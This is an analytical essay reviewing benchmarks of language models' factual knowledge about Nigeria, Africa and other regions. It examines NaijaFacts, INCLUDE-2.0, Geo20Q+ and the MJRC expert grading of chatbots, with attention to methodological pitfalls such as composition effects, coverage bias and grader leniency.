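Each of the 100 questions has the same weight in every country, so the composition effect is zero. The comparison doesn't require classifying questions as "easy" or "hard", and it avoids the problem of a broad theme containing different indicators for different countries.

Matching the questions does not make their answers equally easy to guess. The answers to eight British and nine American questions come from an international database on water and sanitation. Nearly everyone in a rich country has safe water, so a model could do well on some of these questions without knowing the exact figures. Such guessing cannot account for most of the gap. If the models had guessed all eight British answers correctly in English, removing those questions would lower the British score to 44.8 percent. The Nigerian score on the other 92 questions could not exceed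 21.8 percent, so a gap of at least 23 points would remain.

Some questions are also matched only loosely, because the researchers substituted a local equivalent where changing only the country's name would have been unnatural. For example, a question about what "NPC" stands for in Nigeria (the National Population Commission) has to become a question about a different agency for Britain, and people may mention one agency much more often than the other.

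The sources differ too. For Nigeria, 81 of the 100 answers come from a single survey report, so the test contains fewer independent facts than items. The questions may also include details that hardly anybody outside the survey has repeated. For Britain and the United States, a research assistant program searched official statistics for the answers, and the Nigerian authors checked and corrected them. The questions already existed, so the program could not choose the topics, but where several years or definitions would have fitted, it probably tended to find the best-known figure, which a model is also more likely to have learned. This would make the gap look too large, though nobody has measured by how much. A second team could test whether this matters by looking up the answers for all three countries with the same procedure.

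The survey may also be too recent for some of the models. The full report, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), came out in October 2025. One of the small models dates from 2024 and the tested version of Qwen3 from July 2025, so neither can have learned from it. They could have seen some of the figures in a shorter report of key indicators, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24* (2024), published a year earlier. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on the 2006 census, with 9.2 percent correct, than on the recent survey. But the census figure comes from only three questions, which eight models answered in five languages, so 9.2 percent means 11 correct answers out of 120. Asking about the previous round of the survey, in 2018, would be a much stronger check.

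The Nigerian average also combines very different results for two kinds of question. Across all models and languages, accuracy was 8.6 percent on the 81 figures from the survey, but 59.8 percent on 11 questions about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation means. Those 11 questions accounted for more than 40 percent of the correct answers about Nigeria. Doubling their number would have markedly raised Nigeria's score, though the British and American scores might have risen as well.

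Claude Opus 5 marked all the answers, including its own, and nobody checked its marking against human judgement. It accepted rounding, such as 89 percent for 88.9, but no larger error. If it marked its own answers leniently, that could affect its rank among the models, but it would distort the comparison between countries only if the leniency varied by country. The strict rule matters more for interpreting the scores, because an answer that is close to Nigeria's fertility rate, but not a rounding of it, gets no credit.

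The country where a model was built made no clear difference. The three strongest models are all American, and they scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the United States than on Britain. But *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that, on everyday knowledge, models from Europe, Asia and North America with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did best on questions about their own continents. The pattern was less clear when larger models were included. Even a small model trained only on German text did well on questions about North America.

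### The same recipe for 54 countries

Afolabi and colleagues then built a test in English for every country in Africa, with 118 to 125 questions each, and gave all the tests to Claude Opus 5. They added questions on culture and politics, mostly about well-known facts such as landmarks, capitals and leaders. A program fetched the correct values for the statistics directly from the World Bank and the organisation that runs the health surveys.

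| Topic | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

Claude's score on all the questions together was

(689 × 95.8 + 642 × 97.7 + 5,358 × 26.0) ÷ 6,689 ≈ 40.1 percent

If each topic counted equally, the score would be

(95.8 + 97.7 + 26.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 73.2 percent

The same answers can thus be reported as showing that Claude knows well under half of the facts about Africa or nearly three-quarters of them. The difference arises because statistics make up 80 percent of the questions. That share was practical, since a program can fetch thousands of figures from a database, but it doesn't correspond to any natural proportion of facts about Africa. Neither total measures how well Claude would answer the questions that a Kenyan student or a Ghanaian official actually asks.

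The easy topics also make the differences between countries look smaller. Claude's overall scores ranged from 28.8 percent for Chad to 58.4 percent for Morocco, a ratio of about two to one, so an average for Africa describes neither country. If Claude did as well on culture and politics in these two countries as it did in Africa generally, its scores on statistics alone would be about 11 percent for Chad and 49 percent for Morocco, a ratio of more than four to one.

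There is no British or American set of questions on culture and politics to compare with the African one. Claude did so well on the African set that a perfect score on comparable British questions would have been only 4.2 points higher on culture and 2.3 points higher on politics. But a test this easy cannot show whether there is a difference on harder questions. The 97.7 percent score on politics is also almost no evidence of what Claude knows about AI governance, because a model can know who governs Ghana without knowing which Ghanaian agency can fine a company for misusing personal data.

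How well a model knows a region evidently depends on the subject, and on some subjects models can do better on African countries than on Western ones. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested models on questions combining times and places, and predicted that they would do better on Western countries. Llama3-70B instead did best on questions involving African countries and significantly worse on cities in North America. Many African countries have a single time zone and never change their clocks, which may make such questions easier.

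### Identical questions or suitable ones

The questions could not be identical for all 54 countries, because a question about national census results has no counterpart in a country that has never held a census. The researchers instead kept the proportions of topics and answer types the same for each country, and took the facts from that country's own record. This prevents differences in the mix of culture, politics and statistics from affecting the scores, but differences between individual questions can still affect them. If Morocco's political questions concern better-known people than Chad's, part of the difference in scores will come from the choice of people.

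Designers of international surveys have long had to choose between asking everyone the same questions and asking different questions in different places. According to Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Advantages and Constraints on Different Approaches to Question Design*, asking the same questions allows researchers to compare countries question by question, but the questions become less specific and may leave out what matters most in some places. If researchers instead choose the most relevant questions for each population, comparisons between individual questions are hard to justify.

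A flawed question used in every country can be better for comparison than versions improved separately. Behr et al. (2016), in *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys*, recommend that individual countries not improve a flawed question on their own initiative, because measurement error is less of a problem when all countries share it. In a test of a language model, a confusing phrase that lowers accuracy by 5 points everywhere leaves the gap between countries unchanged. Removing the phrase only from the British version would widen the gap by 5 points, although the model's knowledge had not changed. The argument fails if the phrase lowers accuracy more for one country than for another, as when a question assumes an institution that only some countries have.

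For NaijaFacts, Nigerian authors wrote questions for Nigeria, and the team then adapted them to Britain and the United States. Test writers often do the reverse, starting from Western institutions and applying their questions elsewhere, which was one of the worries Bennis and Medin raised about psychology. If the questions fit any country better, it should have been Nigeria, so the large gap in the other direction is more convincing than it would be in a test that started from British questions. The 100 questions don't give a fair picture of everything worth knowing about Britain, or even about Nigeria.

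Survey designers can also combine the two approaches, though this takes more work. A governance benchmark could ask every country whether it has a data protection law in force, when the law took effect and which body enforces it. It could then add separate questions about whatever shapes AI policy in each country, perhaps court rulings in one and a telecommunications ministry's licensing rules in another. The shared questions would allow comparison between countries, while the country-specific ones would show how well a model serves people who need to know about that country. Testers should report the country-specific results separately, because a lower score for one country may only mean that its questions were harder.

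### How often a topic appears, and how large the model is

These tests measure how much models get wrong about different places but don't show why. The most common explanation is that facts about poorer countries appear less often in training text. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of frequency by asking 38 models to list ten academic publications on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference against publication databases, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 94 percent of the time. A reference scored well if it was both real and relevant.

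For 16 models of known size, the results roughly fitted the formula

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how much the model read about it. Size explained 42 percent of the variation in quality, and the number of works explained another 18 percent. The curve is S-shaped: nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. For a topic with a million works and one with a hundred, the formula gives:

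| Model size | Quality, a million works | Quality, a hundred works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

A small gap between scores on common and rare topics is not always a good sign, because a very weak model gets nearly everything wrong on both. As models improve, they learn the common topics first, and the gap grows. It should shrink again only once scores on the common topics are near the maximum and scores on the rare ones catch up.

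NaijaFacts fits the part of this pattern in which the gap grows. In English, the three strongest models were between 37 and 51 points more accurate on Britain and the United States than on Nigeria. For the other five, the average gap was only about 16 to 25 points, because they also did poorly on the rich countries. The strongest models answered more Nigerian questions correctly than the weakest (up to 29 percent in English, against 11), although Afolabi and colleagues write that scale does not help. The strongest models' lead was far larger on the other countries.

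Averages over many topics can hide such weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study by Smith and colleagues, scored 0.85 for quality overall and 0.90 on climate change, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Part of this difference arises because finding ten suitable publications is harder when only 32 exist. The study is also correlational, and nobody has shown that its formula holds for laws or statistics.

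Other experiments use models whose training text is known. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the training documents that contained each answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in 1 to 5. Frequency in training mattered less when the models also received relevant documents with the question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar relationship within individual languages. In Russian, the model had almost perfect recall of facts that occurred more than a thousand times in the training text.

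Adding a few documents later may not be enough to repair a gap in a model's knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes giving trained models further training on documents about places and other entities. The models briefly learned updated facts about entities that had been common in earlier training, then began to forget them. They learned little about rare entities, and nothing about several of them. This is a reason for caution about the proposal by Afolabi and colleagues to add African statistics to training text, at least if developers add them only late in training.

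Afolabi and colleagues doubt that a country's prominence explains their result, because the models scored the same on Britain as on the United States, which is far more prominent online. But both countries are so well covered that comparing them reveals little about what happens at Nigeria's level of coverage. A particular figure may also be rare in writing about a prominent country. For example, a great deal of writing about American politics may never mention the share of births that take place in hospital. The researchers attribute their result to the fact that Nigerian statistics sit in tables inside PDF reports, whereas models learn mainly from running prose. One could test this by comparing models' accuracy on figures that newspapers have quoted with their accuracy on figures from the same report that appear only in its tables.

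### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

A model may have learned a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first concert, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first concert at that club.

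The strongest models had stored between 95 and 98 percent of the facts, but they could not recall 26 to 34 percent directly. The difference between popular and obscure subjects lay mainly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed. It could recall 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least viewed.

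When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning also reduced Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and obscure subjects to 12.5 points. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) suggests that reasoning helps even with simple facts because it gives the model more computation, and because writing down related facts can help it recall the right one.

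Calderon and colleagues define storage and recall in a way that makes recall look worse. They counted a fact as stored if a model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The original passage may also have helped a model infer an answer it had not memorised, though they tried to leave out guessable facts. Neither problem easily explains why obscure facts were so much harder to recall than to store, because the same definitions applied to popular facts.

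These results weaken the claim that Nigerian facts are "absent in every language". A model that gives a wrong answer in five languages may still complete the sentence correctly if it sees the preceding paragraph of the report. The NaijaFacts prompt also told models to reply with the answer alone, which left less room for written reasoning. However, developers are more likely to train on Wikipedia than on survey tables, so many of the Nigerian figures may really be missing. Afolabi and colleagues could test this by giving the models pages from the survey report with the figures removed, and by repeating the questions with reasoning allowed.

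A model that never stored the figures needs better training data or access to the tables, while one that stored them but cannot recall them may improve with more reasoning or different training in answering questions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists other possible causes of wrong answers, including training that encourages a model to hedge on obscure subjects and text-generation procedures that cut off unlikely words. The ordinary score on a country test does not show which cause is responsible.

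### Playing Twenty Questions

Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The World According to LLMs*, tested geographic knowledge with the guessing game Twenty Questions, using a dataset of people and things called Geo20Q+. One copy of a model knew the name of a person or thing and replied yes, no or maybe, while another copy asked questions to work out what it was. From each continent, the researchers chose the 100 people and the 100 things, such as foods, landmarks and animals, with the most page views on Wikipedia. The average success rates of three models were:

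| Game | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 turns | 21.3% | 26.5% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| People, up to 150 turns | 77.8% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Things, 20 turns | 15.5% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Things, up to 150 turns | 46.5% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 34.3% |

With 20 turns, the models identified twice as many famous Europeans as famous Africans. With more turns, the difference disappeared. The models evidently had enough information to identify most of the Africans but needed more questions to do it, 33.5 on average against 25.6 for Europeans. The order of the questions may partly explain this. A model that always asks about Europe and North America before Africa will need more turns to identify Africans, even if it has just as much information about them. For things rather than people, African examples had the highest success rate in both versions, though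 it was only slightly higher than the European rate.

Lalai and colleagues also compared the ten most popular people and things from each of 172 countries. With 20 turns, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 30.9 percent of the people from the Global North and 10.2 percent of those from the Global South. The published figures for up to 150 turns, 71.6 percent for the North and 83.9 percent for the South, are probably swapped. Given the number of countries in each group, they imply an overall success rate of about 82 percent, whereas the published figures for West and East imply about 72 percent for practically the same games. Swapping the North and South figures gives 73 percent and leaves the North ahead.

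The researchers conclude that frequency only partly explains the geographic gaps. They counted how often each name appeared in a public collection of web text and found odds ratios barely above 1, such as 1.003, for a 1 percent increase in frequency. They interpret this as a very small effect, but at that ratio, the odds of success would roughly double for a name that appears ten times as often, because e^(0.3 × ln 10) is about 2. For the famous people in the 20-turn game, the three models' ratios were between 1.002 and 1.003.

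The odds of identifying a European in that game were 2.9 times those of identifying an African. On these estimates, frequency alone would produce that gap only if the European names appeared between 34 and 200 times as often. A tenfold difference would account for roughly half of the gap in log-odds. The conclusion that frequency is only part of the explanation is therefore plausible, but frequency may be a large part. A direct test would compare Africans and Europeans whose names appear equally often. Even that would be imperfect, because the web collection is not the text these models were trained on, and errors in measuring frequency make the effect of frequency look smaller.

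### When a test uses only well-documented facts

Most country tests rely on facts that somebody has already recorded, and these experiments suggest that models will do worse on facts with less written about them. A test built from well-documented facts will therefore usually make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Its effect on the gap between countries is harder to predict. The coverage error for each country depends on the share of its facts that are poorly documented and on how far accuracy drops on those facts. The share is probably larger for poorer countries, which tends to make the test understate the gap. The drop may be smaller for them, if the model already does badly on their best-documented facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of the facts about a rich country are well documented, against 30 percent for a poor one:

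| Case | Accuracy, well documented | Accuracy, poorly documented | Score on the test | Accuracy on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Poor country, fairly well known | 30% | 5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Poor country, hardly known | 15% | 3% | 15% | 6.6% |

When the poor country is fairly well known, the test shows a gap of 50 points, although the gap over all facts is 55.5. When the poor country is hardly known, the test shows a gap of 65 points, although the gap over all facts is 61.4. The test overstates the gap in the second case because the model's accuracy on the poor country is so low that omitting obscure facts raises it less than it raises accuracy on the rich country.

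Claude scored almost 98 percent on capitals and leaders. Its accuracy could fall much lower on harder questions, so a test limited to such basic facts would probably understate the gap badly. Only 8.6 percent of answers about detailed survey figures in Nigeria were correct, so a test limited to those figures could understate or overstate the gap. National AI strategies and major laws get more news coverage than survey tables, and strong models may know many of them, so a governance benchmark limited to these documents is more likely to understate the gap than overstate it.

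Testers can check their own questions for the bias by counting the web pages that mention each fact, then comparing countries separately on common and rare facts. If the gap between countries grows as facts become rarer, it is probably even larger for the rarer facts that the test omits. The gap shrinks again once the facts are so rare that the model scores near zero on both countries.

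## Questions and judgements that come from inside the countries

Counting web pages can show that a fact in a test is rare, but many facts never get into a test, because testers usually take their questions from international databases. An organisation can publish an indicator for many countries only if it can define the indicator the same way everywhere and someone in each country collects the figure. For example, an Indian state might set up a board to hear complaints about an algorithm that decides who gets food rations, and publish the board's rules only in the state gazette. No database would have a column for this, since hardly any other place has such a board. Someone reading the database would have no sign that the board was left out, whereas an empty cell, like the many in the database behind the AI governance audits, at least shows that a value is missing.

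Encyclopedias have a similar effect. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The paper criticised an earlier dataset for including only things that had names in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, in all of the dataset's languages. That rule excluded places such as India's Mahatma Gandhi Marine National Park. Tanwar and colleagues instead took names from lists in English Wikipedia and translated them, but their test still excludes any park that English Wikipedia doesn't list. The models, most of them small and now old, sometimes did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain. One reason may be that the test includes only what English-language editors have written about each country.

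Models also often give wrong answers about local facts in rich countries. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on questions about individual counties in 49 American states. The best models got 56.8 percent of the narrative questions right and less than 15.5 percent of the numerical ones. A fair comparison therefore needs local questions about both rich and poor countries.

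Web search may not fill the gap. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports on the 2026 test of chatbots with live search, which used news from six regional BBC services. Only one of the six publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English.

### Exam questions from 86 countries

Questions can also come from material that people in each country wrote for their own use. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. They come from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and official licences, such as driving tests. About 78 percent are new, and the rest come from existing public benchmarks. Native speakers checked the extracted text and removed questions that depended on pictures or tables. Every question has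 four options and an English translation. As in NaijaFacts, the translation helps to separate poor command of a language from missing knowledge.

Romanou and colleagues sort the questions into four kinds. The scores below are averages for four commercial models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Kind of question | Correct answer | Example | Local language | English |
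|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The same everywhere | Whether a bacterium has a nucleus | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Region-conditional | Depends on a country's rules, institutions or conventions | The voting age | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Region-anchored | Fixed, about one place and widely documented | A country's capital | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Region-embedded | Fixed, about one place and recorded mainly in local sources | A detail of a traditional instrument | 69.3% | 60.8% |

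### Rules and institutions

The region-conditional questions are the closest to governance, since they cover matters such as civil procedure, professional licensing and speed limits. The individual models scored:

| Model | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.8% | 64.4% |

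On average, the models did 5.3 points worse in English. The prompt named the country in both versions, so they did not have to guess whose rules applied. Some of the loss may come from the translations, which GPT-5.5 produced without a full human check. But the models lost only 2 points on region-agnostic questions, which were translated the same way. The other 3 points or so could be because models learn a country's rules mostly from text in its own language, or because legal terms are harder to translate than biology.

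Open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly showed the opposite pattern, with 18 of 20 doing better in English on questions about particular places. An English-only governance benchmark would therefore tend to underrate the strongest models and overrate weaker ones, compared with how well they answer people who ask in their own language.

A wrong answer to one of these questions may be the right answer for another country. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a test built to detect this. It asks questions such as which agency publishes the census figures, supplies the country separately, and pairs each question with a second country where the answer is different, so the tester can see whether the model changes its answer when the country changes. INCLUDE-2.0 has no such pairs, so testers cannot tell from its scores how often a model applied another country's rule.

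The region-conditional category also includes many questions that have little to do with governance, such as those about disputed historical events. EPFL's *Beyond translation* (2025), an article from the Swiss university that led the project, gives the example of why Alexander the Great burned Persepolis. A Greek account might describe it as revenge for the Persian invasion of Greece, while a Persian account might describe it as contempt for Persian culture. Other questions require little local knowledge. One from a Dutch exam asks for a main task of national civil servants. The correct option, advising ministers on policy, would be right in most countries.

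For governance, the most useful measurement would be how much worse models do on rules that only local sources record. INCLUDE-2.0 cannot provide this, because it puts every question about a country's rules in the region-conditional category, whether the rule is famous or obscure. It separates widely documented facts from locally recorded ones only among questions with fixed answers.

### From widely documented facts to local ones

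In the local language, the four commercial models scored on average 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. The gap ranged from 11.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 16.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. The open-weight models had an average gap of 14.4 points. In English, the commercial models' gap was 20.9 points.

Because the questions are multiple choice, these figures probably understate the difference in knowledge. A model that knows nothing and picks at random gets a quarter of the answers right. Correcting for this with the skill formula from the reanalysis of the June audit gives:

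- region-anchored: (83.8 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 78 percent
- region-embedded: (69.3 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 59 percent

The drop is then about 19 points instead of 14.5. Models can also eliminate bad options, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model knew the fact. For example, the options for a Dutch question about the ages covered by juvenile criminal law are three age ranges and, apparently because of an extraction error, the statement that boys suffer more from poverty than girls.

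However, part of the drop follows from how Romanou and colleagues define the categories, as they acknowledge. A question counts as region-embedded if the labeller thinks people would normally need local or specialised sources to answer it. Models learn mostly from widely available text, so they could hardly do as well on these questions as on the others. The size of the drop depends on where the labeller draws the line between well-documented and poorly documented facts.

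GPT-5.5, one of the models in the test, did the labelling. It may have judged facts obscure because it did not know them, which would make the drop partly circular. If this had affected only GPT-5.5, its drop should have been unusually large, but at 13.6 points it was slightly below average. Models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same facts, however, so the comparison doesn't rule out the problem. A better measure would count how often each fact appears in English and in local-language text. Romanou and colleagues leave this for later work.

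To check the labels, two AI specialists independently sorted 100 questions, 25 from each category. Romanou and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two people agreed on 76 percent of the questions and would have agreed on about 26 percent by chance, so kappa is 0.50 ÷ 0.74, or 0.676 before rounding. The appendix shows that this figure is the agreement between the two people, although the main text presents it as the agreement between people and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's agreement with them was a little higher, at 0.727 on average.

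The labels are therefore about as consistent as a human labeller's, which is good enough for comparing large groups of questions. Random errors in them would make the two categories look more alike, so the measured drop would be smaller than the true one. Consistent labels can still be inaccurate, though. The specialists read English translations, and someone who doesn't know Ghana may find it hard to judge how widely people have written about a Ghanaian custom.

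### Questions that models as a group cannot answer

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, do no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. They apply the term to region-anchored and region-embedded questions, of which 13.6 percent are dark. The share is 34.2 percent for Ghana and 30.0 percent for Nigeria, the highest among countries with many questions. Qatar's share is higher but is based on only 259 questions.

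The label is easy to misread because a question can count as dark even if all four commercial models answer it correctly. Four correct answers out of 23 is 17 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most of the 23 models are open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

A model that fails a question in both languages may still know the fact. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, so the English versions depend on how well it understood the originals. In Tangale, one of the 13 Nigerian languages in the benchmark, no model scored above about 34 percent, so GPT-5.5 may well have translated Tangale badly too. A model that knows the answer could then fail twice, once because it cannot read Tangale and once because the English question is wrong. Researchers also disagree about how much language matters in such tests. Afri-MCQA is a set of 7,500 questions that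 native speakers wrote in 15 African languages. Afolabi and colleagues note that the researchers who built it blamed language more than missing knowledge, the opposite of the conclusion from NaijaFacts.

Some dark questions may be faulty. In Ghana, the models did significantly worse than chance on 16.6 percent of the regional questions, about half of the dark ones. Scores that low mean that many models chose the same wrong option. They may have confused a local fact with a better-known one from elsewhere, but the answer key could also be wrong, or the translation could have changed the question. Ghanaian and Nigerian readers could determine which explanation is right for a few hundred questions.

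### Why the exams differ between countries

The high shares for Ghana and Nigeria also depend on which exams the researchers collected. INCLUDE-2.0 contains no English-language exams. Its questions from Ghana are in six languages, including Twi, Ga and Dagbani, although Ghana's laws and most of its secondary schooling are in English. More than four-fifths of the questions from Ghana and Nigeria concern regional facts with fixed answers, compared with about 7 percent of those from Hungary. The Ghanaian and Nigerian exams therefore probably cover mostly local languages, literature and customs. They are useful for testing that knowledge, but of little use for testing whether models know how Ghana regulates data or who enforces Nigeria's technology laws.

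Romanou and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to compare countries, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty. That warning also applies to their own finding about Ghana and Nigeria. The dark questions are a good reason to test models more closely on both countries, but their shares do not measure how much less the models know about them. The benchmark also has no questions from the United States or Britain, so it cannot show how Ghana or Nigeria compares with either.

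Even within one country, exams cover a selective set of facts. Examiners choose facts that belong to a syllabus and have one accepted answer. They will ask which ministry issues a licence, but seldom whether it has enough staff to inspect licensed companies. Exam facts also tend to be in textbooks, so models may be more accurate on them than on facts that appear only in court files or municipal records. The answer key gives the view of whoever set the exam, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers about a disputed event against one fixed answer penalises minority views.

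### Experts in 15 countries grade chatbots

A tester can also ask someone who knows the country to read a whole answer and judge it, instead of using a fixed answer key. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), used this method. It covers Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru in Latin America; Britain, France, Romania and Spain in Europe; and Canada, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India, Indonesia and Japan. The researchers chose these countries to include different regions, political systems and human-rights conditions. None is in Sub-Saharan Africa or among the World Bank's low-income countries, where WorldBench found the largest errors.

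For each country, the researchers picked two sensitive topics, such as the caste system and the demolition of homes as punishment ("bulldozer justice") in India, or the health service and immigration in Britain. A local or subject expert wrote or checked a one-paragraph description of each topic. In 2025, evaluators asked the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, for short descriptions of the same topics, in English and in local languages. Experts who had not written the reference paragraphs then graded the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on four scales:

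| Scale | What it rewards | Highest country averages | Lowest country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Descriptive language without advocacy | United Kingdom, 4.69 | Argentina and Indonesia, 3.75 |
| Factuality | Accurate and precise facts | Brazil and Egypt, 4.38 | Mexico, Romania and Colombia, 3.75 to 3.81 |
| Balance | Fair coverage of the relevant sides | Brazil, 4.12 | Peru, 3.38 |
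| Tone | A style suited to professional use | United Kingdom, 4.56 | Argentina and Indonesia, 4.00 |

The overall score, the mean of the four scales, was above 4.10 for the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and about 3.88 or slightly lower for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. Among the issues, social policy and welfare scored highest, at about 4.13, while historical memory and corruption scored about 3.98, with balance as the main weakness.

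Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots may reinforce existing inequalities in information, since they serve countries such as Britain and Spain better than Indonesia or Peru. But their results fit a North-South divide only loosely. Brazil and Egypt had the highest scores for factuality, and France had one of the lowest for balance. They suggest that chatbots do well on the rights of gay and transgender people in Egypt because human-rights organisations and foreign journalists have documented the subject for decades. How much people have written about a topic may therefore matter more than how rich the country is.

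The choice of topics also makes it hard to compare countries. British experts graded answers about the health service, while Argentine experts graded answers about the military dictatorship. If chatbots handle health systems better than contested history everywhere, the composition effect will give Britain a higher score, even if chatbots answer equally well about both countries on the same topic. A few topics nearly match, such as health care in Romania and Britain, elections in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and corruption in Colombia and Spain. Separate scores for these pairs would be more informative than the country averages.

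### What an expert can notice

An expert on a country can see what a chatbot's answer leaves out. The chatbots accurately described Romania's health system as centred on hospitals and short of staff and money, and mentioned informal payments. They largely omitted the hospital fires, the infection scandals and the patients who had to bring their own supplies, which dominate the debate in Romania. On French secularism, they explained the constitutional principle but often left out the laws on religious symbols in schools (2004), face coverings (2010) and "separatism" (2021).

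A test based on a table of statistics would not detect these omissions. A chatbot could give the right figure for Romania's health spending while having no information about the fires. If the tester thinks of the fires and writes a question about them, the chatbot no longer has to identify them as important. An open question tests whether the chatbot mentions them unprompted.

The same applies to AI governance. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that a country has a data protection law and a national AI strategy. A local lawyer may know that the government never appointed the regulator or funded the strategy. The answer would be true, but it would still mislead someone deciding whether to rely on the regulator.

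Expert grades do not show why a chatbot scored low. The chatbot may lack information about an event, may omit it from a short paragraph as not important enough, or may avoid a controversial subject because of its safety training. Asking a follow-up question about each omission would help to distinguish missing information from the other two reasons. Some of the chatbots may also have searched the web, so the grades describe the answers users received, not what the models had stored. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *New MJRC Study Evaluates Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights*, its announcement of the results, mentions differences between answers in English and in other languages. The published scores do not separate the languages, so readers cannot tell how large those differences were.

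### Comparing grades from different experts

Dragomir and colleagues do not report how many graders took part or how closely they agreed. Every published country average on the four scales, such as 4.69 or 3.38, is a rounded multiple of one-sixteenth, as one would expect if each average came from 16 whole-number grades, one for each of eight chatbots on two topics. The final comparison between countries may therefore rest on very few judgements, even though the researchers put hundreds of prompts to the chatbots on each topic.

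On that assumption, Brazil received 70 points for factuality and Mexico received 60, out of a possible 80. If Mexico's grader had given one more point to ten of the 16 answers, the two countries would have tied. Answers of the same quality could easily produce such a difference if one grader considered a missing date a minor flaw and another considered it serious.

A simple model shows the difficulty:

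grade = quality of the answer + leniency of the grader

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers about two countries both deserve a 4.0. A grader who is 0.3 points too generous gives 4.3, and one who is 0.2 points too strict gives 3.8. That half-point gap is about as large as the one between the MJRC's highest and lowest groups of countries. If each country has its own grader, no calculation can separate the quality of the answers from the grader's leniency, even with thousands of answers. The reference paragraphs add to the problem, because a grader who has just read a very detailed one may notice more omissions.

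As a precaution, the MJRC gave all graders the same written descriptions of each score, and nobody graded a topic for which they had written the reference paragraph. Some graders may have covered several countries, since the researchers chose them for knowledge of a region or a subject. Comparisons between countries with the same grader would be more reliable, but the published results do not show which countries shared one.

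Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, because each one answered questions about all 15 countries. If Mexico's grader was strict with everyone, all eight chatbots lost points. Grok had the highest overall average, 4.59, and Meta AI the lowest, 3.63, a difference that strict or lenient national graders cannot explain. A grader could still favour a familiar brand, and Dragomir and colleagues do not mention hiding the chatbots' names. DW, the German broadcaster, reported on a study by the BBC and other public broadcasters in which journalists graded answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

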